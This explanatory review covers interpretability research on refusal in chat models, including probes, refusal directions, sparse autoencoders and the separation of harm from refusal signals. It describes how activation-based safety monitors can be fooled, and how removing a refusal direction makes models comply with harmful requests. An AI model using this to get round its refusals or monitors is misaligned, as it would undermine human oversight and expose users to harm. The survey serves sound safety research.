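# Reading a language model's activations at the last prompt token: refusal, harmfulness and content before the response begins

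## The last prompt token and the tools that read it

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer users' messages and to refuse some of them. Before it produces the first word of an answer, it processes the whole message and represents the result internally as lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, can read parts of these lists. With fairly simple tools, they can often tell whether the model will refuse before it starts to respond. A safety monitor that used these tools could therefore act on a dangerous request before the model writes any of the answer. It is less clear how much else the monitor could detect, because the numbers that lead to a refusal may not include a record of what the user wanted.

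### From text to activations

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. According to Qwen's *Key Concepts*, a token in Alibaba's Qwen models covers roughly three to four characters of English, and the word "tokenization" becomes "token" plus "ization". The tokenizer also inserts control tokens, which don't represent any text but mark things like the end of a message.

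The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the size that much of this research uses, have around 30 layers and vectors of around 4,000 numbers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the "residual stream". It is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. Its value at one position and one layer is an activation, or hidden state, and all the tools below read activations.

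Elhage and colleagues also point out that information persists in the residual stream unless a later layer deletes it, and that layers can write in different directions without interfering with one another. So one activation could hold information about both a coming refusal and the topic of the request, though experiments have to show whether it does.

Attention in these models is causal, meaning that the activation at each position can depend only on that position and earlier ones. For example, the activation at the third word of a question cannot depend on the fourth. The model computes the activations for the entire prompt in a single computation, the prompt pass, and only the last position can reflect the whole prompt.

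### The chat template

A chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, so the sequence has to mark whose turn it is. A chat template does this by wrapping each message in fixed tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that if the tokens that open the assistant's turn are missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the format for Llama 3, an open model, with the example question "What is France's capital?" In order, the tokens are these:

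| Token or tokens | Role |
|---|---|
| Marker for the start of the text, then a header with the word "user" | Opening of the user's turn |
| What is France's capital | The user's text |
| ? | **Last instruction token** |
| Marker for the end of the message | Template token |
| Marker that opens a header | Template token |
| The word "assistant" | Template token |
| Marker that closes the header | Template token |
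| Line break | Template token and **last prompt token** |

The question mark can draw on the entire question but on none of the template tokens after it. The line break is the first position that can draw on the question and the complete template, and from its activation at the final layer the model computes the first token of the answer. Other formats are shorter: Llama 2 ends the prompt with a closing instruction tag. There is also an exception. A developer can supply the opening words of the answer, as a prefilled response, and then the model starts writing after those words. (Engineers call the prompt pass "prefill", which is a different thing with an unluckily similar name.)

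The template tokens are the same in every conversation, so they carry no information about the request. They allow further computation at positions where the model has learned that a reply comes next. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) deleted these tokens and gave three open models harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard test set of blatant requests. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B. The template clearly matters for refusal, but the experiment does not prove that the decision forms at those tokens, because deleting them also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), every stage of chat training relies on the template.

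The vector at the last prompt token starts out as the vector for a line break, so any information about France in it has to arrive through attention. Attention doesn't have to copy everything from the question, because each token of the answer can later attend to the question directly. The last prompt token only needs enough information to choose the first token of the answer, though it may hold more.

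### Training and scoring a probe

The simplest reading tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that computes one number from an activation h:

score = w · h + b

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation h by a weight from the list w, adds up the products and adds a constant b. To train one, a researcher collects prompts with known labels, such as harmful and harmless, runs the model on each, and stores the activation at the chosen position and layer. The researcher then uses an optimiser to adjust w and b until the harmful prompts score high and the harmless ones low, picks a threshold above which the probe flags a prompt, and tests the probe on prompts not used in training.

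Zhao and colleagues report that their models refuse almost every prompt in AdvBench and in a similar set, JBB. A probe that separates AdvBench from everyday instructions may therefore have learned to detect either harm or refusal, and high accuracy on more prompts of the same kind does not show which. Distinguishing the two requires harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses.

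Suppose a probe gives four harmful prompts the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless prompts the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four harmful prompts, a recall of 75%, and one of the five harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold can increase recall, but it can also increase the false-positive rate. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, doesn't depend on any single threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Here the harmful prompt scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one.

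A probe with a good AUROC can still be useless as a monitor, because harmful requests are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 prompts are harmful, a probe with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 harmful prompts and 999 harmless ones, so only about one in twelve flagged prompts is harmful.

Many papers report plain accuracy, which combines missed harmful prompts and false alarms on harmless ones unless the test set contains only one kind of prompt. Zhao and colleagues test on sets of one kind, so their accuracy figures give each error rate separately. Their detector for Qwen2, which reads the last instruction token, correctly classifies 75% of one set of disguised harmful requests, which is its recall on that set. Its accuracy of 91.6% on harmless prompts that the model had refused means a false-positive rate of 8.4%.

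### Directions from averages

Researchers can also skip the training and subtract averages. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* sets out the recipe: run the model on a number of harmful and harmless instructions, store the activations at the last token, and take

r = m₁ − m₀

where m₁ is the mean activation for the harmful prompts and m₀ the mean for the harmless ones. The result is a direction in activation space, one for each layer. *COSMIC* (2025), a method for choosing among such directions, repeats the subtraction at each of the last five template positions, which for a model of 32 layers makes 160 candidates.

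Suppose an activation had only two entries, one that rises when the model is about to refuse and one that rises with chemistry vocabulary. Two harmful prompts give (4, 1) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 2). Two harmless prompts give (1, 0) and (1, 2), with mean (1, 1). The difference between the means is r = (5, 2) − (1, 1) = (4, 1). To classify a new activation, we multiply it by r entry by entry, add the products, and compare the sum with the score of the point halfway between the means, (3, 1.5), which is 4 × 3 + 1 × 1.5 = 13.5. A new harmful prompt at (5, 1) scores 21 and is classified correctly. But a harmless prompt full of chemistry, at (1, 10), scores 14 and is classified as harmful, because the harmful examples happened to contain slightly more chemistry, which gave r a positive second entry. A probe trained to leave the widest possible gap between the same four points would ignore the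 second entry, put its boundary at 2.5 on the first, and classify the chemistry prompt correctly.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a raw difference of means with a trained probe on Qwen3-1.7B. It finds that the difference of means picks up the topic of the questions and how current their subject is, while the probe mainly picks up the words that open a refusal. The model is tiny, and the refusals studied come from missing knowledge rather than safety, so the result doesn't show how much safety directions have the same problem. It does mean that a "refusal direction" obtained by subtraction may carry some information about topic.

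Researchers usually compare two directions by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A probe's success shows that information is present in an activation, but not whether the model uses it. Directions let researchers test for a causal effect by steering, which here means adding r to the activations of harmless prompts and seeing whether the model starts to refuse.

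### Sparse autoencoders and word readouts

Probes and directions answer only the question that their labels pose. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a large stock of learned directions while using few of them at a time:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one sparse feature and each f is the strength of that feature in the present activation. Training penalises both the error of the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the features, so most of the f's end up at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, others to neuroscience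 or to tourist attractions. The rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals. Templeton and colleagues showed that a strongly active feature usually meant its concept was present in the text, but found it hard to measure how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present. For a monitor, an inactive "toxin" feature is therefore only weak evidence that the request had nothing to do with toxins.

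A word readout translates an activation into a ranked list of words. The oldest version, the logit lens, takes an activation from an earlier layer and applies the matrix that the model normally uses to turn the last layer's vector into a score for every token. Its weakness is that it assumes all layers use the same coordinates. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for that. For each layer, it estimates a matrix J that records how a small change in an activation shifts the final layer at the same position and at later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. It then computes softmax(W · norm(J h)), where h is the activation, W is the model's output matrix, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top entries are words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or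 later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the readout included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it becomes a prediction of the next token, which before a refusal would presumably be the refusal's first word.

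### What a monitor could want from this position

Probing the activation at the last prompt token adds little computation. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe takes about 4,000 multiplications, while the model itself performs billions for every token. The probe doesn't need a second model to screen the prompt. It runs once per prompt, on an activation the model computes anyway, before the model has written anything harmful.

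The information an operator needs from the activations depends on its intended use. The most obvious use is to catch harmful requests that the model is about to answer. A refusal detector misses these requests because the model is not preparing to refuse them, so the monitor needs a signal of harmfulness that is present even without a signal of refusal.

Another use is to record the requests that the model refuses, for instance to notice when one account keeps asking about the same toxin under different pretexts. The refusal signal already identifies these prompts. The operator could read their text or have another model read it, but the activation would be more useful if it represents the subject of the request in a form that takes less compute to search or is harder to disguise.

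Developers may also want to know whether the model refuses for the right reason. Llama 3 refused the question "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", although a strangle is a way of trading stock options. Zhao and colleagues took the question from a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. To detect such a mistake from the activations, the monitor has to read the model's judgement of harm separately from its refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that judgement easier to read at the last instruction token.

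The record of refused attempts and the check on reasons both need information beyond whether the model will refuse. The usual argument for reading at the template tokens suggests that little more may be available there. According to *COSMIC*, activations at these tokens match the model's preparation of its first output token and capture a minimum of conceptual information. That suits a researcher who wants a clean refusal direction, but a monitor is useful here only if something besides the refusal is readable when the model is about to refuse.

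## What it means that a model has already decided to refuse

If a probe at the last prompt token can predict a refusal, saying that the model has already decided to refuse could mean three different things, each of which needs different evidence. The refusal may be predictable, so that someone who has only the activation can tell, much better than by guessing, whether the model will refuse. The activation may be causal, so that changing it changes whether the model refuses. Or the refusal may be final, so that nothing after this point would turn it into an answer. An activation can predict a refusal without causing it, as a barometer predicts rain without causing it. Even if the activation does help cause the refusal, something later could still turn the refusal into an answer.

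The claim that refusal "precedes" something is ambiguous too. It may mean earlier in token order, since the last prompt token comes before every word of the answer. It may mean earlier in the layers, since at any one position the model computes layer 10 before layer 20. Or it may mean earlier in a causal chain, for instance one in which a judgement of harm leads to a refusal and the refusal leads to the word "sorry". A cause can't come after its effect, but many things that come early are by-products rather than causes.

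The last prompt token can affect the answer by two routes. The final layer's output at that position sets the probabilities for the first token of the answer, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on which token it picks. Later positions can also attend directly to what the lower layers computed at the last prompt token. Some of the experiments below test only one of these routes.

### Predicting the refusal

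Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*, trained a separate probe at every layer on the activation at the last prompt token. They used Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.6 27B and Qwen3Guard 4B, an odd choice because it is built to judge the safety of text rather than to chat. Their data contain 4,982 prompts that a model should refuse, based on five sets of harmful questions, and 5,000 harmless prompts based on a collection of everyday instructions. To stop the probes from relying on style, they had a language model rewrite harmful prompts in the style of harmless ones and the reverse. They also kept similar prompts in the same split so that the test prompts would not be near-copies of the training prompts.

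The linear probes reached these accuracies on the test prompts:

| Layer | Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) | Qwen3Guard 4B (36 layers) | Qwen3.6 27B (64 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% | 89.0% | 88.2% |
| 5 | 95.8% | 92.4% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| 20 | 98.6% | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| 28 | 98.3% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

The best linear probe in the first half of each model was between 99.2% and 99.5% accurate. Collu and colleagues warn that they chose these best layers by comparing layers on the test prompts, so the top score is a biased estimate of how accurate such a probe would be on new prompts. This probably matters little here, since accuracy is nearly the same across most layers.

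The labels are a bigger problem. They come from the source datasets, filtered to remove harmful prompts that didn't really provoke refusals, and not from the three models' replies. Collu and colleagues acknowledge that one model may answer a prompt that another refuses. The probes therefore predict which class a prompt belongs to, and they predict a model's own refusals only to the extent that those refusals match the classes. The first row of the table makes this more serious, because the probes are already right almost 90% of the time after one layer. At that point the last prompt token has attended to the words of the prompt only once, which leaves very little room for a decision, so much of the accuracy presumably comes from vocabulary.

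In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) had seven open models of about 2 to 27 billion parameters answer prompts greedily, always taking the most probable next token. A classifier labelled each reply as a refusal or not. They trained a linear probe for each model on 1,000 prompts. On 500 other prompts, the probes predicted from the last prompt token whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996. They used the same 500 prompts to choose which layer to probe, so these figures are slightly inflated too.

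The counts for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that its probe detected more than harm. Half of the 500 prompts are harmful, and the model refused at most 199 prompts, so it answered at least 51 of the 250 harmful ones. A detector that only separated harmful prompts from harmless ones would reach an AUROC of about 0.92 at best, while the probe reached 0.996. The answered prompts may have been milder, in which case a graded measure of harm could close part of the gap. Howard and colleagues also tried an existing probe that flags harmful prompts from the same position, and it predicted refusal poorly. On 200 prompts from JBB, its flags differed from the models' refusals under greedy decoding in 24.5% to 37.5% of cases.

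When requests are plainly worded and answers are decoded greedily, probes can predict refusal from the activations at the last prompt token. Howard and colleagues used no wrapped requests, so we can't tell from their figures how well the probes would do on those.

### Which comes first, the refusal or its wording

Howard and colleagues write that the refusal comes before its wording. As part of their evidence, they traced Qwen2.5 7B, a 28-layer model, with the logit lens. For 17 refusals that open with "I'm sorry, but I", they checked how highly the word "sorry" ranked at each layer just before the model produced it. "Sorry" was the top prediction in none of the 17 cases at layer 18, in 14 at layer 22, and in all 17 by layer 23.

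The claim is right in terms of token order, because the probe works at the last prompt token and "sorry" is the third token of the answer. It is much less clear in terms of layers. The trace comes from positions inside the answer, so it gives no information about the layers at the last prompt token. The best layer for the refusal probe in this model was layer 22, about as deep as the layer where "sorry" becomes the leading candidate. The probes of Collu and colleagues do well at much earlier layers, but their labels may reflect the prompt more than the refusal. On the causal question, Howard and colleagues themselves say that the trace does not identify a point at which the decision is made.

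### Changing the state

Evidence that this state causes refusal goes back to 2024, when Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction. When they removed it from a model's activations, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they strengthened it, the model refused harmless ones as well. This made refusal appear to depend on a single direction. They also used a quick measure of refusal, which adds up the probabilities that the model gives, as its first token, to a list of tokens that typically open a refusal. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) describe this measure in *Do Stop Me Now*.

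In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model has only one refusal direction. They computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some concern safety, such as help with crimes or hate speech. Others concern requests that lack necessary information or exceed the model's abilities, or questions that treat the model as a person. One covers over-refusal. The directions for crime and hate speech are very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, but the similarity between the general safety direction and the direction for incomplete requests is only 0.13.

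These differences hardly matter for whether the model refuses. Joad and colleagues assembled 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts so that the unmodified model refused half of each. Pushing Gemma's activations strongly along any of the eleven directions made it refuse at least 98% of the harmful prompts and at least 88% of the harmless ones. How it refused depended on the direction. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the directions for unsafe content produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

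To explain this, Joad and colleagues looked for sparse features that are active more often on refusal prompts than on ordinary ones. In each of three layers of Gemma, between 421 and 591 of the 16,384 features were among the top thousand for all eleven kinds of refusal prompt. They call these a shared core of refusal features, with a long tail of features for particular styles and subjects. This interpretation seems plausible, but several of the most widely shared features respond to requests for harmful or illicit content, so the core may represent harm as well as refusal.

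Removing a direction is a harder test than adding one because it shows whether the model needs the direction to refuse. In Gemma, removing the crime direction cut refusals of the harmful test prompts from 50% to zero, and removing the general safety direction cut them to 11%. Llama still refused 38% of the prompts without its general safety direction. Joad and colleagues suggest that Llama has redundant paths to refusal. If so, a monitor that tracks one direction in Llama could miss some refusals, even though adding that direction reliably causes them.

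They call the token just before the response the model's "decision state". I would not put much weight on the name. They give the token's index in the chat template as −2, which usually means the second-to-last token of the prompt. More importantly, they steer the model during generation, so the steering also acts on the tokens of the answer. The experiment shows that the directions can cause refusals, but it can't show that the model has already decided at the last prompt token.

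### Whether the refusal is final

Howard and colleagues built their method because models often fail to refuse consistently when their tokens are sampled at random. Most chat systems sample this way instead of always picking the most likely token (greedy decoding). A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and higher values give unlikely tokens a better chance.

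On prompts that the seven models had refused under greedy decoding, 91.9% of replies at a temperature of 2 were still refusals, averaged over models and test sets. The lowest rate was 84%, for Qwen3.8 27B on one of the test sets. When Howard and colleagues drew ten replies per prompt, they got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal on 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model.

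Some refusals fail at ordinary temperatures as well as at the extreme temperature of 2. On harmful prompts that it refuses under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 7B gave a coherent non-refusal in 4.3% of samples at a temperature of 1 and 6.2% at a temperature of 2. If every prompt had the same 6.2% risk, about 47% of them would fail at least once in ten draws. None of the seven models failed on that many prompts, which suggests that the failures are concentrated on some prompts and that other refusals are quite firm.

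This is strong evidence that the decision is not final at the last prompt token, because the activation there is the same in all ten draws. Temperature is applied only after the last layer, when the model turns its scores into probabilities. The same activation led to both refusals and answers, so it fixes at most a probability of refusal. That probability can be very close to 1. On the plain harmful and harmless requests of JBB, Llama 3.1 8B kept 99.7% of its greedy refusals at a temperature of 1. Models that write out a chain of thought before they answer produce much more text in which the outcome could change.

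### Probes that read the opening words

A very accurate refusal probe may be detecting only the first words of the upcoming answer, because refusals open in very similar ways. Qwen2.5 7B refused 91 harmful JBB prompts under greedy decoding, and 87 of those replies began with "I'm sorry, but I".

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives an example. When Qwen3 1.7B refuses for lack of knowledge, it nearly always opens with "As of my knowledge cutoff". When the study translated its refusal probe into words, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as".

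The study then pushed the activation at the last prompt token along the probe's direction for 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. Before the push, 10% of the answers opened with typical refusal words, and none was a refusal. After a push nearly as large as the activation, 97% opened with refusal words, but only 30% became refusals, and the rest still gave an answer. Supplying the opening words without changing the activation also produced refusals about a third of the time.

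The experiment's design partly explains this. The push came after the last layer, where no later position could attend to it, so it could change the answer only through the first token. A push at a lower layer might do more, but the study leaves that for future work. Within these limits, the activation causes the opening words but only partly causes the refusal.

Pushing away from refusal had a larger effect. Of 30 questions that Qwen3 1.7B had refused, only 17% still ended in a refusal after a strong push, and 77% got a wrong answer. Gemma 2 2B changed less, keeping at least 26 of its 30 refusals under moderate pushes. How much the outcome depends on the opening therefore differs between models. Whether safety refusals use the same direction is an open question.

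If the opening words carry so much of the signal, the first token's probabilities should predict refusal without any probe. Kainan and Zychlinski tested this on about 3,000 chats in four classes: harmful requests, thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation. They assigned each chat to the class of its nearest neighbours, comparing only first-token probabilities. Accuracy was 97.4% to 99.8% in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for which they had only the probabilities of the top 20 tokens. Their labels follow the type of prompt, as in the data of Collu and colleagues. But in one test they asked several small models for a Black Forest cake recipe, with and without a system prompt that forbade it. With the ban, the first-token probabilities moved towards those of the refusals, although the request was harmless.

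The probe of Howard and colleagues probably detects a little more than standard openings. Their system also has a text check, which lets a prompt through as soon as the greedy reply stops matching a list of known refusal openings. In Qwen2.5 7B, the check missed 44 refusals among the 500 prompts, and the probe confidently identified 17 of them with no false alarms. But Howard and colleagues had set the confidence threshold on these same prompts, and the missed refusals may have typical openings of their own. Replies that begin by agreeing and then decline ("I can help you with creative writing, but I cannot ...") are a cleaner test. Only 31 of the 8,512 greedy refusals were of this kind, and 6 of those came from Llama, where this use of the probe was switched off. The probe recovered 5 of the other 25, which is weak evidence of a refusal signal apart from the opening words.

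### Probes that read the prompt

A probe can also go wrong by detecting features of the prompt instead of what the model will do. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether internal readings could predict harmful text or tool use before a model produces it. In Llama 3.1 8B, their probes identified the prompt's domain almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When they trained a probe on one domain and tested it on another, transfer was zero or negative in five of six pairings.

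These readings come from the last token of unsafe prefilled responses rather than of prompts. An unsafe answer has already begun at that position, and the probe has to predict whether the model will continue it. Predicting a refusal at the end of a prompt is a different task, so we shouldn't compare 0.801 with the 0.99 of Howard and colleagues. The result still matters, because a refusal probe trained on blatant requests could likewise be reading only the prompt.

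### Controls for a claim of decision

To show that a model's state predicts refusal, researchers need to label prompts by the model's own replies, and they should choose the layer using different prompts from those they report results on. They also need to measure how well the prompt's text predicts refusal without the activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* did this by training classifiers on the wording and other features of the questions. Its refusal probe beat the best of these classifiers by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3 1.7B and by 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B the margin was 2.2 points, which is within the noise. That model refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, so the question alone was nearly enough to predict refusal. The same could easily happen with blatantly harmful requests.

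Another baseline is a network with random weights. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes its use for Othello-GPT, a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Probes could reconstruct the board from the trained model's activations but not from the untrained network's, so they relied on something the model had learned. A refusal probe should also predict refusal better than the first-token probabilities do, because otherwise it adds nothing to what the model's output already shows.

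Testing a causal claim requires intervening on the activation. In Othello-GPT, researchers altered the activation until the probe decoded a different board, and the predicted moves changed to match. The equivalent test for refusal is to change only the last prompt token's activation and then judge the whole reply, because the first word can be misleading. The intervention must also have a larger effect than pushes of the same size in other directions. In Gemma 2 2B, a moderate push along the refusal direction turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 7% for random directions. But random directions may be too easy a comparison. Fomin and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B with emotion directions in a blackmail scenario, and the effects looked less specific when compared with those of directions for cats, weather and sports.

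Showing that a model's decision to refuse is final requires sampling many responses to the same prompt, at the temperature the system will use. Because developers can prefill a response, it also requires trials in which the response opens with words the model did not choose. None of these studies ran both tests on safety refusals.

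## Judging a request harmful and refusing it as two separate signals

Most probes are trained on data with hardly any harmful requests that the model answers or harmless requests that it refuses. Without such cases, the harmful requests are exactly the ones the model refuses, so training a probe for harm is the same as training a probe for refusal.

### One probe with two names

Suppose a researcher runs 200 prompts through a model, with this result:

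| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 100 | 0 |
| Harmless request | 0 | 100 |

To train a harm probe, the researcher labels the top row 1 and the bottom row 0. To train a refusal probe, the researcher labels the left column 1 and the right column 0. Both rules give the label 1 to the same 100 prompts, so the two probes are trained on the same activations and labels and end up with the same weights.

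The researcher can tell whether the probe tracks harm or refusal only by testing it on prompts from the two empty cells. Suppose the researcher finds 20 harmless requests that the model refuses and 20 harmful ones that it answers. The probe flags 18 of the refused harmless requests and 3 of the answered harmful ones. Its predictions match refusal on 35 of the 40 prompts (87.5%) and harmfulness on the other 5 (12.5%). Pooling these prompts with the original 200 can easily hide this failure. If the probe gets 196 of the original prompts right, its accuracy as a harm probe on all 240 is still 84%.

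Published papers give different names to similar contrasts. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) compares activations at the last prompt token for 450 AdvBench requests and 450 everyday instructions from the Alpaca set, and calls the difference a refusal direction. *RARE* (2026) compares 200 AdvBench requests with 200 Alpaca instructions at the same token, but calls the contrast harmfulness. It then scores its steering by how often the model responds harmfully to harmful instructions, which removing refusal would also change. Either name is defensible because the contrast contains both signals, but a reader can't tell from the name which one the direction carries.

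### Four groups of prompts at two positions

Zhao and colleagues looked for harmless requests that Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B refuse, and harmful requests that they answer. The harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of alarming-sounding questions that includes the one about strangling options. The harmful requests came partly from Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 classes of unsafe request, some of which models often fail to refuse. Because the models refuse less without the template tokens, the researchers guessed that the models detect harm by the end of the user's text and form the refusal over the tokens that follow.

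To test this, they computed two centres for each layer and reading position. One is the mean activation of harmful prompts that the model refused, and the other is the mean activation of harmless prompts that it answered. Any other prompt then gets a score:

s = cos(h, refused harmful centre) − cos(h, answered harmless centre)

Here h is the prompt's activation and cos is cosine similarity. If the similarity is 0.82 to the refused harmful group and 0.74 to the answered harmless group, the score is 0.08, and the prompt counts as closer to the refused harmful group. A negative score means it counts as closer to the answered harmless group.

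At the last instruction token, on average, harmful prompts that the model answered were closer to the centre of the refused harmful prompts, and harmless prompts that it refused were closer to the centre of the answered harmless prompts. This held in all three models and across most layers. At the last prompt token, each group was closer to the centre that matched the model's behaviour rather than the prompt's content. This reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

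Zhao and colleagues repeated the measurement at the two tokens before the last instruction token and at every template token, averaging over layers 9 to 20. The last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of unusual prompt grouped by harm in all three models. In Llama 2, they also compared each prompt's harm reading at the last instruction token with its refusal reading at the last prompt token. The two readings were positively correlated for ordinary prompts. Refused harmless prompts had clearly low harm readings, while many answered harmful prompts still had positive ones.

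### Datasets and final tokens

The refused harmless prompts and the answered harmful prompts could group as they do at the last instruction token simply because of the datasets they came from. The refused harmless prompts come from XSTest, as do some of the prompts behind the answered harmless centre. For this position, Zhao and colleagues counted a harmful prompt as answered if the model answered it without the template tokens. That let them take more of these prompts from AdvBench and JBB, which also supplied the refused harmful prompts. It also means that the "answered" harmful prompts include many that the model refuses with its normal template.

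The same explanation does not work at the last prompt token. There, the XSTest questions that the model refused cluster with the AdvBench and JBB requests, apart from the XSTest questions it answered. There is therefore better evidence that prompts group by refusal at this token than that they group by harm at the last instruction token.

A related problem is the token that ends the user's text. XSTest questions end in a question mark, while many AdvBench requests end in an ordinary word, and activations at the two differ regardless of what the request is about. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested a harm direction read at the last instruction token across 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, the final token of the instruction explained how prompts scored along that direction, and the study stopped using the direction as a comparison for refusal.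 The scores also reflected something besides punctuation, because after the study subtracted the average score for each final token, pairs of models with the same training recipe still agreed on which prompts scored high, with a mean correlation of 0.74 in most recipes.

The cluster score also has limits. Zhao and colleagues set the boundary at zero because that assigns each prompt to the nearer centre, but they say the right boundary may lie elsewhere because the groups overlap. The layer-by-layer results are averages over prompts. Most importantly, the score shows only which difference dominates at a position, and a probe could find others there. Activations at the last prompt token could cluster by refusal and still contain a weaker signal of harm.

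### How far apart the directions are

Zhao and colleagues next took a harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and a refusal direction from the last prompt token. Adding either one to harmless requests made the models refuse. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time at its best layer, and the refusal direction 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction in Llama 2 and Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models base refusals on the harm signal but that it is sometimes not enough by itself.

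The two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. For comparison, the activations of refused prompts have an average similarity of 0.57 to the refusal direction, and those of answered prompts −0.14. But the centres used to compute both directions come mostly from refused harmful and answered harmless prompts, the two filled cells of the table. Because the labels are nearly the same, almost all of the difference between the directions must come from the reading position.

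Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that the similarity between the harm and refusal directions can depend heavily on the token positions they are taken from. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, the similarity was 0.16 when he took the harm direction at the instruction token and the refusal direction at a later position. It was 0.977 when he took both at the instruction token. He attributes the high figure to overlap between the sets of prompts behind the two directions and calls it close to a tautology.

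The similarity between the two directions also varies by layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes both directions from the same 300 AdvBench requests and 300 harmless prompts, one at each position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions are most similar around layer 12 and diverge between layers 20 and 28. The paper reports a similar structure in five model families. Part of the late divergence would probably appear whatever the directions represented, because in its last layers the model is preparing to predict the next token at each position. That token is a fixed template token after the user's text and the first word of the answer after the template.

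*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) made a comparison that doesn't depend on position. It measured how activations differed between refusal and compliance in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network. The shift associated with refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a similarity between −0.10 and 0.10. Harm showed up weakly in the middle layers, while the refusal shift kept growing into the late layers.

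### The reply inversion task

Adding either direction causes refusals, so a refusal alone can't show whether a direction represents harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a task in which a harm signal and a refusal signal should push the answer in opposite ways. They wrapped each request in a description of what the user wants and asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if the prompt could and "No" otherwise.

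If a direction represents harmfulness, adding it to a harmless request should change the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". If it represents a tendency towards negative replies, adding it should leave the answer at "No". In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests changed "Certainly" to "No". Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests mostly left the answer at "No", and subtracting it from harmful requests left it at "Certainly".

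An unchanged answer could just mean that the intervention was too weak, so the most informative result is one where the answer changed. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly". If the direction represented harmfulness, subtracting it would have made a harmless request look even more harmless to the model, and the answer would have stayed "No". The refusal direction therefore affected the answer as a signal for negative replies would. Llama 3 gave similar results with a differently worded question. Zhao and colleagues had to adapt the wording to each model because some models ignored the question and responded to the original request.

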